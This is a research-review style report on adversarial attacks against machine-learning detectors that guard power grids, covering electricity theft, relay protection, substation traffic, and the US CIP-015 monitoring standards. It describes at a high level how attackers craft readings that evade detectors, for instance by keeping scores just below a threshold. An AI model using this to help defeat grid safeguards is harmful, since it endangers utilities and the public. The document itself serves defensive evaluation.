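The training data may explain why a network that classifies 97.5% of days correctly would accept a day with 0.2 kWh. The scaled-down thefts kept at least a tenth of the true consumption, or about 3 kWh for an average customer, so the networks had few examples of theft that looked like an almost empty day. Some of the normal records probably came from homes whose owners were away, which would have trained the networks to classify very low consumption as normal. *SearchFromFree* does not test this explanation. If it is right, a rule that flags any occupied home reporting less than 2 kWh would catch a typical attack in every row of the table, although a thief could respond by reporting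 slightly more.

The researchers drew the training data for the attacker's substitute model from the same Irish homes as the utility's, and some days appeared in both samples. A real thief might lack this advantage, and might do worse with data from another country or decade.

### Detectors that guard protective relays

A protective relay disconnects a line or a transformer when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. An attacker who sends the relay false current readings can make it disconnect healthy equipment. Researchers have therefore proposed detectors that check whether the readings that triggered a disconnection look like those from a real fault.

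Unusually, the detector learns to treat genuine faults as "normal", so a false alarm means that it has misclassified a genuine fault as an attack. This may do little harm if the alarm only notifies an operator, but if the alarm stops the relay from acting, the fault could damage equipment or injure someone.

Khaw, Jahromi and colleagues (2024), in *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems*, tested an autoencoder detector on a simulated power plant that supplies the grid through three substations and four lines. The detector reads 240 successive current measurements. It caught all the simple attacks, in which the attacker scaled up the current readings or injected high values, and raised no false alarms.

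The evasive attacker in this experiment could replace the readings sent to the relay. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights, but very little about the substation except that it was connected to a power plant. Khaw and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might be a disgruntled employee or a contractor who had helped install the detector.

The false current readings had to exceed the relay's setting, or the relay would not act. They also had to keep the reconstruction error below the detector's threshold in every overlapping window. When the researchers calculated each window separately, the joins contained small jumps that the detector could flag.

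Khaw and colleagues report a 100% success rate but not how many attacks they tried. They based the successful attacks on a simulated fault from a different, much smaller network with a different voltage and equipment. When they started from scaled-up normal readings instead, the calculation reduced the reconstruction error but could not produce a successful attack. Even with full knowledge of the detector, the attacker therefore needed a plausible example of a fault, which a generic simulation could supply.

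They conclude that utilities should keep the detector and the details of the substation confidential. Their results only weakly support secrecy about the substation, because the attacker succeeded without those details. Secrecy about the detector might help more, but they did not test an attacker who lacked access to it.

Khaw and colleagues do not explain how they chose the threshold for the reconstruction error. They also do not report the lowest error the attacker could achieve, which would help a defender more than the success rate. A lower threshold would stop the attack, but it would also flag genuine faults unless the false readings always had larger errors than those faults.

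### Retraining a transformer detector

Jahromi, Khalaf and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a more secure reconstruction-based anomaly detection model*, studied the relay that protects a power transformer. The relay compares the current entering the transformer with the current leaving it, after allowing for the change in voltage. If 100 amps enter and the equivalent of 98 leave, the difference is probably measurement error. If only 40 leave, there is probably a fault inside. The relay has its own tolerance, which grows with the total current because measurement errors do too.

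They used a real-time simulator to generate 62,208 genuine faults on the same benchmark grid that Khaw and colleagues used, and trained four kinds of network to rebuild ten-millisecond windows of the readings. They set each threshold by finding the values that caught the most attacks and choosing the one with the fewest false alarms.

That rule requires examples of attacks. Jahromi and colleagues appear to have set the thresholds on the same 1,000 attacks for which they report results. All four detectors caught 100% of them, but a result obtained this way is little evidence of how well they would detect attacks the designers have not seen.

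The false alarms are more informative. The study gives precision, the share of alarms that are genuine attacks. If the test included all the faults that the researchers had set aside for it, about 6,200, precision translates into the following false alarm rates, before and after retraining with PGD:

| Detector | Precision before | Precision after | False alarm rate before | False alarm rate after |
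|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder | 88.7% | 76.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Fully connected autoencoder | 98.5% | 99% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | 93.6% | 92.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Retraining more than doubled the linear autoencoder's false alarms but caused little or no increase for the other three detectors. The linear autoencoder is the simplest of the four and probably could not represent both the genuine faults and the extra examples.

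Unlike a classifier, an autoencoder learns only from genuine faults, so examples added in retraining cannot be labelled "attack". Jahromi and colleagues instead took random sequences, altered each one until the detector accepted it, and then trained the network to rebuild these sequences as badly as possible. With readings scaled from −1 to 1, the worst output for a reading of 0.3 is −1, and for a reading of −0.5 it is 1. Learning to give such outputs makes the network's reconstruction error on these sequences large, which triggers the alarm.

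The altered sequences came from three methods: PGD; DeepFool, which looks for a small change that just crosses the detector's decision boundary; and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the most influential reading at each step. The detectors caught none of these sequences before retraining, but afterwards they caught every new sequence made with the same method.

Training on one attack method protected the networks less reliably against the others. The linear autoencoder missed every JSMA sequence after training on either PGD or DeepFool, and the LSTM missed every one after training on PGD. Training on JSMA protected all four networks against all three methods, so a defender who can train on only one method would do best with JSMA, at least on this grid.

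These detection rates are all either 0% or 100%, which suggests that the sequences from each method closely resembled one another. The researchers created the test sequences before retraining the detector, so none of the attacks were adapted to the new version. Their procedure also lowers the reconstruction error without checking whether the readings would trigger the relay. They therefore did not test the defence against an attack like the one by Khaw and colleagues, which had to both evade the detector and trigger the relay.

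The convolutional network's perfect precision also calls for caution. In the simulated faults, each generator's output varied by only 10 MW, in steps of 2 MW. The test faults must have been very similar to some training faults, and a detector can do well on near-copies without being able to judge a fault under different conditions.

### Shuffled and time-ordered tests

Hoque and colleagues measured how much this kind of similarity can flatter a detector. They used a public data set that combines recorded network traffic with electrical measurements from the same moments. It contains normal operation and five attacks: a backdoor, password guessing, false data injection, ransomware, and a reverse shell, which gives an intruder remote control of a machine. They divided it into 1,529 half-second windows and tested the same random forest in four ways:

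| Test | Training and test data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Random windows from the whole recording in both | 0.96 |
| Time-blocked | Neighbouring windows stay together | 0.93 |
| Rolling | Train on the past and test on the next stretch, eight times | 0.88 on average, from 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Final hold-out | Train on the first 75% of each recording and test on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Shuffling time windows before dividing them into training and test sets leaks information about the test set into training. If the test set contains the window from 10.0 to 10.5 seconds, for example, the training set may contain the windows just before and after it. Little changes in half a second, so the detector has trained on two near-copies of the test window with the correct label attached. It can then classify the test window correctly without having learned what distinguishes the attack. A detector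 in a control centre doesn't have this advantage because it cannot train on future data.

The leak explains only part of the fall. Keeping neighbouring windows together removed the leak and lowered the score by just 0.03. Hoque and colleagues attribute most of the remaining fall to drift, meaning changes in the data during the recording. The rolling test fits that explanation, because scores generally declined for later stretches even though the detector had more training data by then. Each recording lasted only minutes. A detector in service for months would probably face larger changes and need retraining.

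Four other types of model also lost between 0.05 and 0.12. A neural network that reads five successive windows lost the most, falling from 0.99 on shuffled data, the best score of any model, to 0.87 in the rolling test. Anyone who compared the models on shuffled data would have chosen it, but with the data in order it did no better than the simpler random forest (0.88) or gradient boosting (0.89). These differences are too small to rank the models, but they give no reason to prefer the more complicated one.

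Even with the windows in order, a detector can learn to recognise the session instead of the attack, because the data set's creators recorded each attack in a separate session. The two features that influenced the random forest most, the number of packets and their total length, could simply reflect how busy the network was during that session. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat all the scores from this data set, including the 0.80, as upper limits.

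The recorded attacks can also be easier to detect than those that should most worry a defender. In one shuffled test, the random forest caught every false data injection. The injections in this data set made the current fluctuate far outside its normal range, by about 11 standard deviations. They are very different from the consistent injections on simulated grids, which keep the measurements in agreement with one another.

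### Editing the detector's input directly

The quickest way to test a detector's robustness on recorded data is to edit its input values. Hoque and colleagues let a simulated attacker change each feature by up to a tenth of its normal spread. Without an attack, the detector's macro-F1 was 0.96.

| Attack | Unprotected | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes, keeping the most harmful | 0.79 | 0.93 |
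| PGD on a substitute model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive, electrical features only | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive, electrical and traffic features | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Nobody could carry out these edits on a grid, because real network messages could not produce the edited values. The features include the number of packets in a window, their average length and their total length. The total must equal the number multiplied by the average, but the attacker in this test can change all three independently. The simulated attacks that obey the power-flow equations are better evidence of what an intruder could do.

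The scores also cover six classes, so they fall whenever the detector confuses one attack with another. An operator would still get an alarm if the detector mistook ransomware for a reverse shell. A macro-F1 of 0.34 therefore does not mean that the detector missed two-thirds of the attacks.

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies described earlier, made this detector more robust but left it with a false alarm rate of 9.1%. Hoque and colleagues present this rate as a trade-off for the added robustness. However, in a separate shuffled test, the unprotected random forest recognised only 91% of normal windows, so its false alarm rate was also about 9%. Smoothing may have added fewer false alarms than they suggest, and the detector may have raised too many even without it.

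PGD did no more harm to the random forest here than random changes did. Decision trees compare one feature at a time with a fixed cut-off, so a tiny change usually has no effect on the output and there is no useful gradient. An attacker using PGD therefore has to compute the changes on a different model and transfer them to the forest. The adaptive attacker, who queried the forest itself, did much more damage. Tests that use only transferred gradient attacks can make a tree-based detector look safer than it is.

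*Penetrating the Power Grid* (Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, 2025) tested transferred attacks on data from a laboratory testbed. Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory had published the data, which come from a small power system with two generators and four relays. Each row contains 116 electrical measurements and 12 log entries. The recorded attacks include false commands to open a breaker, changed relay settings and readings that imitate a fault.

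The simulated attacker was an insider who knew which features the detector used and had a separate sample of the data, but did not know the detector's model. The insider trained other models and used FGSM and JSMA to alter the test data. The table gives accuracy for two sizes of FGSM change and for JSMA:

| Detector | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.45 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
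| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 94.6% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

Naive Bayes, which treats every feature as independent, was a poor detector even before any adversarial attack. Half of the rows were attacks, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

For the two tree-based detectors, overall accuracy greatly understates the harm. Mutua and colleagues mixed the altered attacks with unaltered normal rows, on which the detector should do as well as before. Suppose the random forest originally classified 85% of each half correctly. The normal rows then contribute about 42 percentage points to the accuracy whatever the attacker does. Under JSMA, accuracy is 64%, so the attacks contribute about 22 of a possible 50 points, a detection rate of roughly 44%. The same estimate gives 47% for XGBoost and about 1% for naive Bayes. The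 study's own recall figures cannot confirm these estimates, because for most tests they are averages over both classes.

If the features ran from 0 to 1, as is common, the largest FGSM change (ε = 0.45) would move each of them by almost half its range. At ε = 0.05, the accuracy of the tree-based detectors fell by only six or seven points.

Mutua and colleagues criticise earlier research for ignoring what an attacker can really do, and their account of the insider is more careful than most. But their own experiments have the same weakness, because they edit rows of a data set rather than the traffic or measurements behind them. Each row includes voltages, currents and the impedance that follows from them. FGSM changes all three without keeping them consistent, so even a simple check of one against the others might expose the attack.

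### Altered values in real substation traffic

For their third data set, Hoque and colleagues used traffic from real and virtual substations. The messages follow IEC 60870-5-104, a standard for sending measurements and commands between control centres and substations. They divided the traffic into 7,107 two-minute windows, of which 637 contained attacks, and let the detector read only the message headers. At a false alarm rate of 2.4%, or about six false alarms per eight-hour shift, it detected:

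| Attack | Detection rate | Attacked windows |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking reports | 98% | 65 |
| Replaying old messages | 87% | 105 |
| Intercepting and altering messages | 35% | 207 |
| Posing as a legitimate device | 32% | 148 |
| Changing a reported value | 11% | 112 |

Blocking or replaying messages changes their number and arrival times, which can be seen in the headers, but a false value is in the payload, which this detector does not read.

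The detection rates for altered values are still above the 2.4% expected by chance. The attacker's presence probably disturbs the traffic even when the headers do not contain the false value. Hoque and colleagues looked for such disturbances in the sequence of commands, but none of the attacks introduced an unfamiliar command. Only interception led to noticeably rarer commands than usual.

Between 91% and 96% of the attack windows that the random forest missed had a confidence below 0.7, so an operator could catch more of them by sending low-confidence windows to a person or to a check of the grid measurements. The workload depends on how many normal windows also fall below 0.7, which the study does not report. If 10% did, there would be about 24 extra normal windows to review in each eight-hour shift.

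Unlike the first data set, this one had no time-ordered test, so the rates might be lower on traffic from a later month.

### Which gaps a threshold could close

On real traffic, a lower threshold might recover some of the altered values because the attacks leave faint traces. To see what happens without such traces, Hoque and colleagues simulated traffic and measurements together on the 14-bus grid. They set each detector to a target of 5% false alarms and obtained about 6%:

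| Data the detector reads | Attack on message traffic | Crude change of values | Consistent injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic features | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals of the measurements | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

A detection rate of 6% is no better than chance here, so moving the threshold would not help. Adding the residuals makes the crude changes detectable, but detecting consistent injections still requires comparing the data with something else, such as the grid's normal states. By design, false values do not affect the simulated traffic features, so the experiment illustrates the limit but does not prove that real traffic behaves the same way.

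For electricity theft, a stricter threshold would probably help for a short time. The attack stops as soon as the attacker's model classifies the day's readings as normal, so many of the false days are likely to lie just inside the boundary. A stricter detector could flag these until the thief adjusted to it. More lasting protection would need data that the thief does not control. A classifier that processes one day at a time cannot take into account that a home reporting 0.2 kWh used 32 kWh every day last month. A meter on the local transformer could also help. If the transformer supplied 330 kWh to a group of homes whose own meters added up to 300, about 30 kWh, minus losses in the wires, would be unaccounted for. *SearchFromFree* notes that such equipment costs money to install and maintain.

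The relay detectors can make less use of extra data because relays have to act within a fraction of a second. A reading from the far end of the line could contradict a false local one, but Khaw and colleagues note that their detectors rely on a few measurements from one substation because of this time limit. Neither relay study tested a detector with an independent source of data. A utility could give the detector more time by letting it raise an alarm without blocking the relay, but the alarm would then come after the line had disconnected.

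Drift calls for both resetting the threshold and retraining the detector. If normal traffic has changed and produces higher scores, an operator can restore the old false alarm rate by resetting the threshold on recent attack-free data. This will not restore a lost ability to distinguish attacks from normal traffic. For that, the detector would need retraining on newer examples of both, preferably from the same recording session so that it could not tell them apart by how busy the network was.

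## Grid operators and real incidents: what is known from practice

A new rule will soon require US utilities to look for anomalies in the traffic inside their most important control networks. Each utility can choose its own detector and decide how much deviation to accept, and that decision may depend as much on how many false alarms staff can investigate as on the danger of an attack. Documented attacks on power grids offer little guidance on how much deviation to accept, because in the best-known ones the attackers broke into company systems and sent commands rather than altering readings to evade a detector.

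### What US utilities will have to monitor

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the US transmission grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid and submits them to FERC for approval.

In January 2023, FERC told NERC to write a standard for monitoring traffic inside control networks. Earlier standards concentrated on the electronic security perimeter, the guarded border between a control network and everything outside it. They did not require anyone to monitor what intruders or authorized suppliers did inside that border. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the order that approved the new standard, took effect on 2 September 2025.

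Under CIP-015-1, utilities must detect and evaluate anomalous network activity and keep the related data. They must also protect this data from deletion or alteration, since an intruder might try to remove the evidence.

The standard covers computer systems that NERC grades as high impact, and medium-impact systems accessible from outside through a two-way network connection. The grade depends on what the equipment does and how much risk it could pose to the grid. These standards protect the bulk power system, which under US law excludes local distribution, so they don't cover household meters. A utility could therefore comply without any detector for electricity theft or demand-manipulation attacks.

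FERC approved the standard but ordered NERC to extend it to the systems that control electronic and physical access, because an intruder who takes over one of these systems can enter the control network as a trusted user.

NERC's board adopted the wider version, CIP-015-2, on 17 June 2026, after an industry ballot with 87% approval, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC approved it on 10 August 2026, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*. Dragos sells monitoring software, but the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, also reports the approval.

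Neither version is enforceable yet. Dragos gives the following timetable:

| From 1 October | Additional systems that utilities must monitor |
|---|---|
| 2028 | High- and medium-impact systems at control centres and their backups |
| 2029 | Access-control systems and shared computing infrastructure associated with those centres |
| 2030 | The remaining medium-impact systems with outside connections, for instance at substations and power plants |
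| 2031 | Access-control systems and shared infrastructure associated with these remaining sites |

### A standard without a threshold

Georgoulis (2026), in *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, quotes the central requirement, under which utilities must have methods to detect and evaluate anomalous network activity. The requirement sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. Nozomi Networks' *NERC CIP-015 in Practice #5*, a blog post by another monitoring vendor, notes that NERC's glossary does not define "anomalous". The wider version, CIP-015-2, leaves this open too, as NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2025) repeats the requirement for "one or more" detection methods.

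Under NERC's *CIP-015-1*, a utility can show that it complies by providing records of detected anomalies, the settings of its monitoring system, a baseline of normal traffic, or documents that describe another method. Under this wording, a utility could probably use a very tolerant detector and still comply, as long as it documented the settings.

NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024) explains that the drafters did not prescribe a baseline because they wanted flexibility. A separate edition nevertheless states that each utility is expected to compare its traffic continuously with an established baseline.

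That comparison doesn't have to involve machine learning. MRO, a regional body that works with NERC, gives an example in *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*. Control centres use a protocol called DNP3 to communicate with equipment in the field. A utility knows which of its computers should send DNP3 messages, so it can raise an alarm when any other computer sends one.

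Such a rule has no score or threshold, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The list of permitted computers determines its tolerance. If an intruder takes over a listed computer, the rule accepts the intruder's messages too. But the defender can see exactly what the rule accepts, which is much harder with a neural network.

Another weakness of a baseline taken from recorded traffic is that the recording might already include an intruder. Dragos reports that a group it calls Voltzite maintains persistent access to US electricity and telecommunications networks. If a utility recorded its baseline during such an intrusion, the intruder's traffic would count as normal, much as poisoned training data can raise a learned detector's tolerance. Comparing the baseline with the connections engineers intended to allow would reduce this risk.

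CIP-015 also concerns network activity, which may look normal even when a measurement is false. In the recorded substation traffic, a detector that read only message headers found 11% of the windows with altered values. Compliance with the standard is therefore weak evidence that a utility could detect a consistent false data injection. But an attacker must first reach the meters or the network, and internal monitoring might expose that intrusion.

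FERC justifies its approval by citing better detection and a clearer view of traffic inside the perimeter, but it gives no measured detection rate. This reasoning is sensible for networks with no internal monitoring, though it doesn't help a utility choose between two detectors or set their thresholds.

### Machine learning in grid operation

Grid operators are interested in machine learning, but the uses they describe are often unrelated to detecting attacks. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the operator of most of the Texas grid, lists applications in operations and planning, including more accurate forecasts and software that advises control-room staff when conditions change quickly.

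PJM (2024) is more cautious. It describes experiments with artificial intelligence and concludes that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

Some learned models have come closer to operational use. Zhang and colleagues mention iTesla, a European project that used decision trees to judge whether the transmission grid would remain stable after a disturbance. Researchers also validated a similar method on the Entergy system in New Orleans.

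An attacker might also want to deceive forecasting and stability-assessment models, since a wrong result could lead to a bad decision. But a utility that forecasts demand with a neural network doesn't necessarily use one to check its measurements for attacks. The growing use of machine learning in control rooms therefore doesn't indicate how many learned anomaly detectors are in service.

### How intruders attacked real grids

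*A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers broke into the information systems of Ukrainian electricity distribution companies in 2015 and caused significant power outages. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid, the CrashOverride malware tried to send illegitimate commands to field equipment, according to MRO.

Dragos attributes the 2016 outage to a group it calls Electrum. It links the same group to a December 2025 attack on wind and solar power in Europe, which it describes as the first large-scale coordinated attack on distributed energy resources (small generators and similar equipment spread across the grid). The attribution is the company's own. Dragos gives only a one-line account of the 2025 attack and does not explain how it worked or whether monitoring detected it.

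An attack through commands requires a different kind of detection from a false data injection. If malware opens a breaker, the meters correctly show that the line carries no power. The measurements agree with one another, so the bad-data test does not flag them. A learned detector might flag the outage as unusual, but only after the breaker has opened. An alarm for DNP3 messages from an unfamiliar sender could come earlier, when the malware sends its first command, unless the malware is running on a permitted computer.

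None of these accounts describes an intruder who had to evade a machine-learning detector, and they are too brief to establish whether the companies had one. The attacks show that intruders can reach grid equipment and cause outages, but not how such a detector would have performed.

Research on adversarial attacks often cites the Ukrainian cases as motivation, as Zhang and colleagues and the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* do. The incidents support the assumption that an attacker can get inside, but not the further assumption that the attacker would then calculate subtle changes to the measurements.

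Intruders can also escape detection because a network is poorly monitored. FERC cites a 2023 report on an exercise in which staff of the US cybersecurity agency CISA posed as attackers. They gained access to an organisation's network through a domain controller, a server that manages user accounts, and insufficient monitoring helped them stay undetected.

Poor monitoring seems to be common, and an intruder at a site with no internal monitoring has no detector to evade. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the industrial environments it assessed. The exact figure may be unreliable, because the company benefits when utilities buy more monitoring and its customers may not be typical.

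### Why alarm load pushes tolerance upward

Attacks are so rare that a detector can find almost all of them and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it examines a million windows of traffic, of which 10 contain an attack. It detects 95% of attacked windows and has a false alarm rate of 2.4%, the rate of the header-only detector on substation traffic. On average, it raises

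- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms,
- 0.024 × 999,990 ≈ 24,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 2,500 is genuine. The general formula is

share of genuine alarms = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of windows with an attack. When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. Improving detection from 95% to 100% adds half a true alarm in this example, while halving the false alarm rate removes 12,000 false ones.

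With two-minute windows, a million windows cover nearly four years of traffic from one source, and the detector raises about 17 false alarms a day. If each takes 15 minutes to check, that is more than four hours of work a day. A utility with 20 such sources would need 86 hours of checking a day, the full working day of about eleven people.

Staff in that position may start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly, which is often called alert fatigue. According to FERC, five trade associations warned that the wider monitoring standard could cause it. They expected utilities to need different tools inside and outside the perimeter, which would increase both the traffic to examine and the number of false alarms. FERC's summary of their comments gives no figures, and FERC ordered the extension anyway.

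CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on how machine learning could affect grid operation. The problems it considered included data overload and the growing mental load on operators. A detector that raised thousands of false alarms would add to that load.

The quickest remedy is to raise the threshold, which also makes the detector more tolerant. To see the cost, assume that the scores of normal and attacked windows both follow bell curves with the same spread, a simplification that real scores may not fit. The figures of 95% and 2.4% then determine how far apart the curves are, and we can calculate the effect of other thresholds:

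| Threshold, in standard deviations above the normal average | False alarm rate | False alarms per million windows | Attacked windows detected, of 10 | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.4% | 24,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 3.1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.0 | 1 in 140 |
| 3.7 | 0.01% | 100 | 4.6 | 1 in 23 |
| 4.3 | 0.001% | 10 | 2.6 | 1 in 5 |

At the highest threshold, the utility with 20 sources would have about one false alarm a week, which its staff could investigate thoroughly. But the detector now misses about three-quarters of the attacked windows. It also accepts scores more than twice as far above the normal average as it did at first, and an attacker who knew the threshold could push scores right up to it without raising an alarm.

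The loss may be smaller if an attack spans several windows. Suppose all 10 attacked windows belong to a single 20-minute attack and the detector has an independent 26% chance of flagging each one. The chance that it raises at least one alarm is then 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. An adaptive attacker who keeps every window just below the threshold removes this advantage, because the misses are no longer independent.

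A second test can reduce false alarms without making the first detector more tolerant. Suppose the utility keeps the original threshold and checks every alarm against grid measurements, and this check keeps 90% of true alarms but only 1% of false ones. About 240 false alarms and 8.6 true ones remain, so one in 29 is genuine. This works only if the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. If a storm disturbs both the traffic and the measurements, the second test may confirm the first one's false alarms.

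Both the 95% detection rate and the ten attacked windows in a million are illustrative. Most utilities probably have too few confirmed attacks to estimate either figure. They can count false alarms every day and hear about them from the people who investigate, but they don't see missed attacks until those cause damage. A utility that adjusts its threshold based on experience will therefore tend to raise it.

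FERC wants anomalies identified "with a high level of confidence", which also favours a high threshold. But it wants them detected early, when an intruder may have left only small traces. The right threshold depends on how much damage an undetected intruder could do and how quickly, which differs between a control centre and a small substation.

### Missing constraints in the research

According to literature reviews, much research on adversarial attacks ignores what makes a real target difficult to attack. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 earlier reviews of adversarial machine learning, in fields from speech recognition to self-driving cars. Only five considered the particular properties of their field. For power grids, these properties include physical laws and the older detectors that an attacker also has to evade.

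Zhang and colleagues list four questions for future attack research: whether an attack is feasible, what the attacker knows, what effect the attack has and when it happens. They want more practical attacks and also criticise the neglect of adversarial risks in grid applications. Their review therefore supports both scepticism about existing attacks and more research on them.

Zibaeirad and colleagues compared their survey with five earlier surveys of smart-grid security, published between 2020 and 2023, none of which discussed adversarial machine learning. The omission reflects how new the subject is to grid-security researchers, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous the attacks are.

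The gap is similar for phasor measurement units, which measure voltages and currents many times a second with precise time stamps. In *Trustworthy cyber-physical power systems using AI*, Cali, Catak and Halden (2024) write that the effect of adversarial attacks on anomaly detection with these devices still needs to be explored. They tested four attacks: BIM, BIM with momentum, PGD and the "Madry attack".

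All four attacks follow the model's gradient in small steps, and "Madry attack" is usually another name for PGD, so they are less varied than they seem. A grid operator would probably learn more from seeing one of the four repeated under the physical and access limits of a real grid than from seeing a fifth gradient method added.

These reviews are more useful for identifying unrealistic assumptions than for measuring how common those assumptions are. For example, Khaw and colleagues gave their attacker the detector's weights, and Islam and colleagues gave theirs months of past readings. *SearchFromFree* assumed that every customer in its data was honest, so any undetected theft would have counted as normal consumption.

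A real attacker would need the right knowledge and access at the same time. Experiments that vary one condition and keep the others favorable to the attacker can therefore make an attack look easier than it would be in practice.

### Do the laboratory attacks matter in practice?

There is a good case for giving these attacks low priority. An intruder who can send a command to open a breaker does not need to calculate false readings that persuade an operator to open it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model from attacks on the hardware and software that run it. An intruder who controls the detector's computer could switch the detector off or delete its alarms, which is probably easier than finding measurements that satisfy both the detector and the power-flow equations.

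This argument is weakest for electricity theft. A thief wants to be billed for a false reading, so deceiving the detector is part of the crime rather than an unnecessary step. The thief also has physical access to the meter. Theft causes much less damage than a blackout, but it may be the more likely setting for evasion.

Past incidents are also weak evidence of what attackers will do once detectors are common. In the United States, the first monitoring deadline is still two years away. Intruders had little reason to learn to evade detectors that many of their targets lacked. The new standard gives them more reason, particularly if many utilities buy the same few products, because an attacker could then study one detector and use the results against several companies.

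Some intruders already collect information that could help them plan an attack. Dragos reports that Voltzite has gathered data on grid layout and operational settings in the United States. An attacker would need to know the grid layout to build a consistent false data injection. Another group, Kamacite, systematically explored US operator interfaces, meters and remote gateways between March and July 2025.

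But the same information is useful for simpler attacks, such as choosing which breakers to open. The reconnaissance shows that attackers are interested in how the grid works, but not that they plan to falsify readings or deceive a learned detector.

Basic security gaps seem more urgent than adversarial attacks for a utility with no internal monitoring. A list of permitted senders and good protection for user accounts would address methods that intruders have already used. A utility about to rely on a learned detector has more reason to take the laboratory results seriously, because a detector that fails under mild, physically feasible attacks may give staff false confidence. Finding this weakness before installation is also cheaper than replacing the detector later.

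A utility could test a detector without endangering the grid by running it on a live copy of the grid's data. The unaltered copy would show how many false alarms to expect on ordinary days, during storms and during maintenance. Testers could then add attacks to a second copy, at first without knowing how the detector works and later adapting the attacks to it. The attacks would still be artificial, but the normal data and the false alarm count would be real.

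Compliance records would be a poor substitute for this test. CIP-015-1 requires utilities to keep data associated with activity they have judged anomalous. If a detector classifies an attack as normal, the utility may never judge it anomalous and so need not keep the data. The records could then contain only the attacks the detector caught, which would make its detection rate appear to be 100%.
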